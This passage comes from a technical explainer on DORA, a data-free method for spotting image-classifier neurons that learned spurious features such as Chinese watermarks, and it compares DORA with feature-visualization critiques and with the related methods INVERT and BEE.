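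This is a serious problem for anyone who uses generated images to explain how a network reaches its answers. It is less serious for DORA, which usually compares neurons in the second-to-last layer, where the scores are higher and where Bykov and colleagues found that the angles agree. Applying DORA to early or middle layers would be riskier. But Geirhos and colleagues caution that even in late layers, similar activations don't show that the network computed them in the same way.

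They also prove a theoretical limit. Suppose someone knows a neuron's highest and lowest outputs and the images that produce them, and wants to predict its output on a new image. Guessing the midpoint every time is never wrong by more than half the neuron's range. Geirhos and colleagues show that no other way of using this information can guarantee a better result. For any prediction rule $D$ and any neuron, there is another possible neuron $f'$ with the same extreme images and outputs, which they write as $\Phi(f')$, for which

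$$\big\| f' - D(\Phi(f')) \big\|_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

The left-hand side is the rule's largest error on any image. The person also can't reliably tell whether the output will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't help. The guarantee is possible only under very strong assumptions, such as that the output is a straight-line function of a single number.

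This is a worst-case result, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces neurons this misleading. They mention experiments in which people used generated images to predict, better than chance, which of two photographs would activate a neuron strongly. The theorem also extends to natural signals, so switching to real photographs wouldn't avoid the problem. DORA is partly protected because it measures how neurons respond to the generated images and doesn't try to predict those responses. Two neurons could still respond alike to every generated image but differently to most photographs, and DORA would then wrongly treat them as similar.

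Later work suggests a more practical worry, that the optimisation often doesn't produce a good image in the first place. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) generated images for ImageNet's 1,000 categories with the standard method, which builds the picture from waves as DORA does. They then had each network classify its own images. ResNet50 gave the intended category for only 21% of them and DenseNet121 for 16%, although the optimisation had been raising that category's score. ConvNeXt, a newer network, reached 60%. These figures depend heavily on the settings. With larger images, ResNet50's share fell to about 3%.

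They also plotted how ResNet50's second-to-last layer responded to images of five dog breeds. Photographs formed five clusters, but the images generated by the standard method all landed at a single point away from those clusters. Such plots can distort distances, and dog breeds should be fairly close under DORA anyway. Even so, if the generated images for many unrelated neurons share the same artefacts, those neurons' activation vectors will look more alike than they should.

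The results for hidden neurons are worse. Görgün and colleagues compared the generated images for 90 hidden neurons in ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. The AUC was 0.31, so the photographs usually produced the stronger response. But Geirhos and colleagues found that generated images usually activated neurons in a ResNet50 much more than photographs did. Differences in settings or layers could explain the disagreement. A DORA user can partly check for failed images without any data by testing whether each neuron responds more strongly to its own images than to those generated for other neurons.

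*VITAL* also proposes a better way to generate images, by matching the network's internal responses to those for real photographs. ResNet50 correctly classified 99.9% of the resulting images, and 58 study participants described them more accurately than images from competing methods. But the method normally uses 50 reference photographs per neuron, so it can't simply replace DORA's image generator when no suitable data is available.

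Larger networks may not make the flagged neurons easier for a person to judge. In the human experiments of *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), neither bigger models nor bigger training sets made individual neurons easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can deliberately make its visualizations misleading while barely changing how it handles ordinary images. They recommend using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm what it does, and combining it with real images. For DORA, that means treating a flagged neuron as a lead to test on images with and without the suspected feature.

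## What did DORA find in widely used image models?

Bykov and colleagues applied DORA to four publicly available networks: ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, all trained on ImageNet, and CLIP ResNet50. In each of the three ImageNet networks, they found neurons that detect Chinese characters. ImageNet has no category for Chinese writing, but some of its photographs carry Chinese watermarks, so the neurons presumably learned this from those.

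### The watermark test

The synthetic signals of some flagged neurons contained shapes resembling Chinese characters. To check this impression, Bykov and colleagues took one ImageNet photograph from each of 998 categories, leaving out "carton" and "terrapin" because their photographs already had watermarks. They then made a copy of each photograph and added seven characters at a random position, chosen randomly from the 20 most common Chinese characters. In a second version of the test, they used random English letters instead. Random strings prevent a neuron from scoring well just because it recognises a particular word.

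For each neuron, DORA calculated the AUC, here the chance that a random watermarked image activates the neuron more than a random clean one. The two images can show different things, such as a watermarked dog and a clean bus, so a neuron scores high only if the watermark affects it more than most differences between photographs do. A slight response to the watermark isn't enough, even if it is consistent.

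### Flagged neurons in the four networks

In ResNet18, LOF flagged neurons 7, 99, 154, 160, 162 and 393. (Bykov and colleagues report five outliers but list these six.) Neuron 154 had an AUC of 0.94 for Chinese watermarks, the highest in the layer. Its natural signals, from a million ImageNet training photographs, also include pictures with Chinese watermarks. Six neurons picked at random would include the layer's best watermark detector only about 1.2% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. This calculation slightly favors DORA, because Bykov and colleagues chose what to test for after seeing the neuron's images.

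Six of neuron 154's neighbours on the map (81, 129, 282, 347, 439 and 489) also respond to Chinese watermarks, but LOF flagged none of them. Bykov and colleagues don't report a spurious feature for the other five flagged neurons.

In MobileNetV2, LOF flagged 13 neurons. Four of them (397, 484, 806 and 1131) had synthetic signals with patterns like Chinese characters. The watermark test showed a distinct cluster of highly sensitive neurons on the map, including three of the flagged neurons.

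LOF flagged 10 neurons in DenseNet121, including neuron 768, another detector of Chinese characters. LOF flagged neuron 427, which detects Latin letters with an AUC of 0.84, only when Bykov and colleagues raised the contamination setting from 1% to 3.5%. Three of its neighbours also had high scores for Latin text.

For CLIP ResNet50, Bykov and colleagues used a much lower contamination setting of 0.25%, and LOF flagged six neurons. Neuron 1865, which had the highest outlier score, responds to white images and backgrounds. That is unusual for a layer that mostly detects complex things, but the researchers don't show that it leads to wrong answers. They suggest that the other five neurons detect rare but natural concepts, though they admit that it is hard to explain why these neurons are outliers.

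The researchers then looked through the CLIP map by hand and found several meaningful clusters. One contains five neurons for explicit or pornographic content, and others contain neurons for reptiles, money and places in Asia. The explicit-content neurons might be the most interesting find for someone auditing CLIP, but LOF flagged none of them.

The last column of this table counts the flagged neurons that Bykov and colleagues identified as spurious, all of which detect characters.

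| Network | Neurons examined | Flagged | Confirmed as spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | 4 |
| DenseNet121, 1% setting | 1,024 | 10 | 1 |
| DenseNet121, 3.5% setting | 1,024 | about 35 | 2 |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 2,048 | 6 | 0 |

Excluding the 3.5% setting, LOF flagged 35 of 4,864 neurons, and Bykov and colleagues confirmed 6 of them. Thirty-five is a manageable number of neurons to look through. Some of the other 29 may also have learned spurious features that nobody recognised.

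DORA's misses are harder to count. In ResNet18, LOF flagged only one of the seven neurons in the Chinese-character cluster, though it couldn't have caught all seven because it flagged only six neurons in total. Checking the neighbours of each flagged neuron would have revealed the rest. That check doesn't help when LOF flags no neuron in a cluster, as happened with the explicit-content neurons in CLIP. The watermark test covers only watermarks, so nobody knows how many other spurious features DORA missed in these networks.

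Neuron 427's place in the last column is debatable. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) ran a similar watermark test on the output neurons of 20 ImageNet networks. The categories most sensitive to Latin text were ones like "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable clue. They concluded that detecting Chinese characters is Clever Hans behaviour, but that detecting other kinds of text can't be called that.

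DORA flagged all these neurons without any data, but confirming what they detect required photographs. These don't have to come from the training set, and adding watermarks to them is easy. However, a person first has to guess the feature from the synthetic signals, which is much easier for Chinese characters than for a colour cast or subtle texture.

### How much the results changed between versions

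The first version of DORA flagged mostly different neurons. In ResNet18, eight of ten outlier detectors agreed on neurons 154, 168 and 314. Neuron 314 is another neuron that responds to Chinese characters, while 168 responds to fountains and splashing water, which seems harmless. Of these three, only neuron 154 is among the six flagged in the final version.

In DenseNet121, both versions flagged neuron 768, but the first named neuron 885 as the Latin detector instead of neuron 427, which the final version named. The CLIP results changed even more. In the first version, Bykov and colleagues highlighted neurons for pornography (95), drugs (946), the Second World War (135), the army (242) and obesity (22). None of these is among the six flagged in the final version, though neuron 95 appears there, only in the cluster they found by hand.

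Besides the new distance measure, the final version uses three to five images per neuron instead of one, one outlier detector instead of ten, and lower contamination settings. The published results don't show which change mattered most. The two strongest Chinese-character findings, neurons 154 and 768, were still flagged after all these changes, so they are probably not artefacts of a particular setup. The rest of a flagged list seems to depend a lot on the setup, so it is worth running DORA with several setups before concluding that a network has no suspicious neurons.

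### Do the detectors survive retraining?

To test whether adapting a network to a new task removes its spurious features, Bykov and colleagues retrained all the weights of DenseNet121 on 224,316 chest X-rays from CheXpert. The retrained network diagnosed X-rays in the validation set with an AUC of about 0.88.

After retraining, neuron 768 still detected Chinese characters and neuron 427 still detected Latin text, though its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.81. DORA flagged both neurons again. In the paper's first version, neuron 885's AUC for Latin text rose from 0.77 to 0.81, which Bykov and colleagues took as a sign that retraining had strengthened the effect. Since one Latin detector's AUC rose slightly and the other's fell slightly, it seems more likely that retraining made little difference.

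One possible reason, which they mention in the first version, is that X-rays often carry a small R or L to mark the patient's right or left side. That might make a Latin detector useful to the network, but not a Chinese one. The Chinese detector may have survived because nothing in the X-rays caused training to remove it.

This result comes from one network and one new task, and Bykov and colleagues didn't test whether either neuron affects a diagnosis. Such an effect is plausible, because the network that Zech and colleagues trained to tell hospitals apart relied partly on the metal tokens in the corners of X-rays. A neuron that detects letters could help a network take the same kind of shortcut.

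### Detecting a watermark and relying on it

A neuron that detects watermarks might have little influence on the network's output, or other neurons might cancel its effect. A high AUC in the watermark test therefore shows that the layer contains information about watermarks, but not that this information changes the output.

Bykov and colleagues have some evidence that ResNet18's Chinese-character neurons affect its classifications. They ran the neurons' synthetic signals through the whole network, which mostly classified them as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". When they generated images for those output neurons, the images also contained patterns like Chinese characters. The result for "carton" fits earlier findings. Li and colleagues documented the shortcut in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022), and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant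 Subspaces* (2022) describes the same strategy in VGG16, also trained on ImageNet.

However, synthetic signals activate these neurons far more specifically than a photograph with a faint watermark would. A more direct test would be to set neuron 154's output to zero and check whether the model still misclassifies watermarked photographs. The DORA paper reports no such experiment.

*Mark My Words* partly fills this gap. Bykov, Müller and Höhne measured how well each neuron separates watermarked from clean images, whether the watermark raises or lowers its output. If $A$ is the neuron's AUC, the measure is

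$$d = \max(A,\; 1 - A).$$

Nearly all of the 20 networks had output neurons that were highly sensitive to Chinese watermarks. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 categories were affected. The categories with the highest average scores across networks included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton". A watermark can raise a category's score without making it the network's answer, because another category may still score much higher. But Li and colleagues found that adding transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation images reduced performance by 10.6% on average.

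Bykov, Müller and Höhne also tested the effect of removing neurons from DenseNet161, a larger relative of DenseNet121. They kept its weights fixed and trained a new output layer on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. They then repeated the training without the neurons that had the highest $d$ for Chinese watermarks. Leaving out 0.5% of the neurons, about 11, made the new output neurons much less sensitive to the watermarks. Accuracy did not change significantly even when they left out 10%.

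So the new output layer picked up watermark sensitivity from a small number of neurons, and removing them did little harm to performance. But the researchers chose those neurons with the watermark test, not with DORA. Removing only the neurons that DORA flagged might work less well, because DORA can miss many members of a cluster, as it did in ResNet18.

### When a spurious feature is too common to stand out

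Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that DORA is limited by its assumption that spurious features are rare within a layer. If many neurons share a spurious feature, LOF compares them mostly with one another, so they no longer look anomalous. This limitation matters because a network that relies heavily on a spurious feature may well devote many neurons to it.

Work on medical images suggests that image models do learn spurious features. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, applied DORA to a middle layer of a ResNet50 that classifies skin lesions, using only melanoma images. The outliers they name are neurons for rulers and white hair, which can appear in skin photographs but are not signs of cancer.

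They had also pasted a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, into 20% of the melanoma images. The network came to depend on it so much that adding the circle to every test image cut accuracy from 87% to 28%. SpRAy grouped images with the circle into a cluster, but Pahde and colleagues don't name the circle among DORA's outliers. This only suggests that DORA missed it, since they don't say so. They also warn that dominant spurious features may not show up as outliers, and give the example of a timestamp that they added to images of the digestive tract.

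They also found that a weighted combination of neurons usually picks out images with a spurious feature better than the best single neuron does. DORA compares neurons one at a time, so it could miss a feature that many neurons each represent only weakly.

The test by Pahde and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent test of DORA, but it isn't fully independent. They work at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, two of them also belong to TU Berlin and BIFOLD, and another, Lapuschkin, is thanked in the DORA paper for discussions. They call the images they used natural signals but describe them as generated, so it is unclear whether they ran DORA without data. They don't report how many flagged neurons turned out to be spurious. Other papers, such as *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (2024), cite DORA without testing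 it. No unconnected group seems to have published a replication of the ResNet18, MobileNetV2, DenseNet121 or CLIP findings.

### Putting names to neurons

Bykov and Höhne, with three other researchers, went on to develop a way of describing neurons in words. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) introduces INVERT, which searches for the concept, or combination of concepts, that a neuron detects best. For a neuron $f_i$, it chooses

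$$\underset{s}{\arg\max}\; \mathrm{AUC}(f_i, s),$$

where $\mathrm{AUC}(f_i, s)$ is the neuron's AUC for telling images with concept $s$ from images without it. This is the watermark test turned around. Instead of choosing a feature and looking for neurons that detect it, INVERT starts with the neuron and looks for the feature. It builds combinations step by step, keeping the best candidates each time, and tests whether the result is statistically significant.

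INVERT could help explain flagged neurons that nobody can interpret, such as most of the six in CLIP. It gives clearer answers than DORA but lacks DORA's main advantage of working without data. INVERT needs labelled images, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, although nobody has to outline the concept within each image. If no label mentions watermarks, INVERT can't identify a neuron as a watermark detector.

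In his thesis, *Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks*, Bykov (2026) presents these as successive steps. He first analyses relationships between neurons to find spurious correlations, then labels individual neurons, and finally breaks the model's decisions down into small combinations of concepts. The last step addresses how much a feature contributes to an answer, which DORA leaves open.

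### BEE: looking for spurious features in a classifier's weights

A different group, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), tackled that question in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*. Their method, BEE, names spurious features without looking for unusual neurons. It starts with a model such as CLIP that represents pictures and words as vectors in the same space, and adds an output layer with one set of weights per category. Each category's weights start as the vector for its name, so the weights for "fire truck" start as CLIP's vector for those words. Training on ImageNet then moves these weights towards whatever helps to recognise pictures of fire trucks, including things that merely appear alongside the trucks.

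To find out where the weights have moved, BEE needs a list of candidate concepts. It uses one model to write captions for the training images, extracts key phrases from them, and uses a language model and WordNet to remove phrases that name or describe a category. For each remaining concept $c$ and category $k$, it calculates

$$s_{k,c} = w_k^{\top} M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{\top} M(c),$$

where $w_k$ is the category's trained weights and $M(c)$ is the concept's vector. The score is high if the concept favours category $k$ much more than the category it favours least. BEE sorts the scores and keeps those before the point where the curve falls furthest below a straight line between its ends. Unlike the number of neurons that DORA flags, the number of concepts that BEE reports therefore depends on the scores.

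BEE linked "firemen", among other concepts, to "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues tested this link by generating 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checking them by hand. The classifier recognised the peafowl in all of the first set but in only 5.3% of the second. It labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck", though none of the pictures contained one. This shows that adding the feature changes the classifier's output, which is the kind of evidence for reliance that DORA's findings lack.

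Another of the paper's examples is less clear. Adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog cut the share classified correctly from 99.8% to 10.6%, but only 37.2% were classified as "American lobster", the category BEE had linked to shrimp. ImageNet has a category for carbonara, so some of the other classifications may have been reasonable descriptions of the pasta.

The same pictures also misled networks unrelated to CLIP. ResNet50 recognised the peafowl in only 30.1% of the pictures with firemen, while Swin-B, a newer network, recognised it in 81.5%. Păduraru and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem comes mainly from ImageNet rather than from CLIP.

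Another experiment tested whether knowing the spurious features helps to remove their influence. It used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which landbirds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water, with all the exceptions removed from the training data. A classifier trained normally got 43.2% right on the hardest combination of bird and background. Penalising it for treating BEE's concepts as evidence for one category over another raised its accuracy to 57.9%. Using random concepts unrelated to the categories raised accuracy only to 46.6%, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right concepts. The gain was much smaller on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where accuracy on the hardest group rose from 9.6% to 10.4%.

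BEE can't replace DORA when the training images are unavailable, because it needs those images to train the output layer and to build its list of concepts. It also finds only concepts that appear in the captions. A model-generated caption would probably include firemen, but it might well omit a faint watermark across a picture of a carton.
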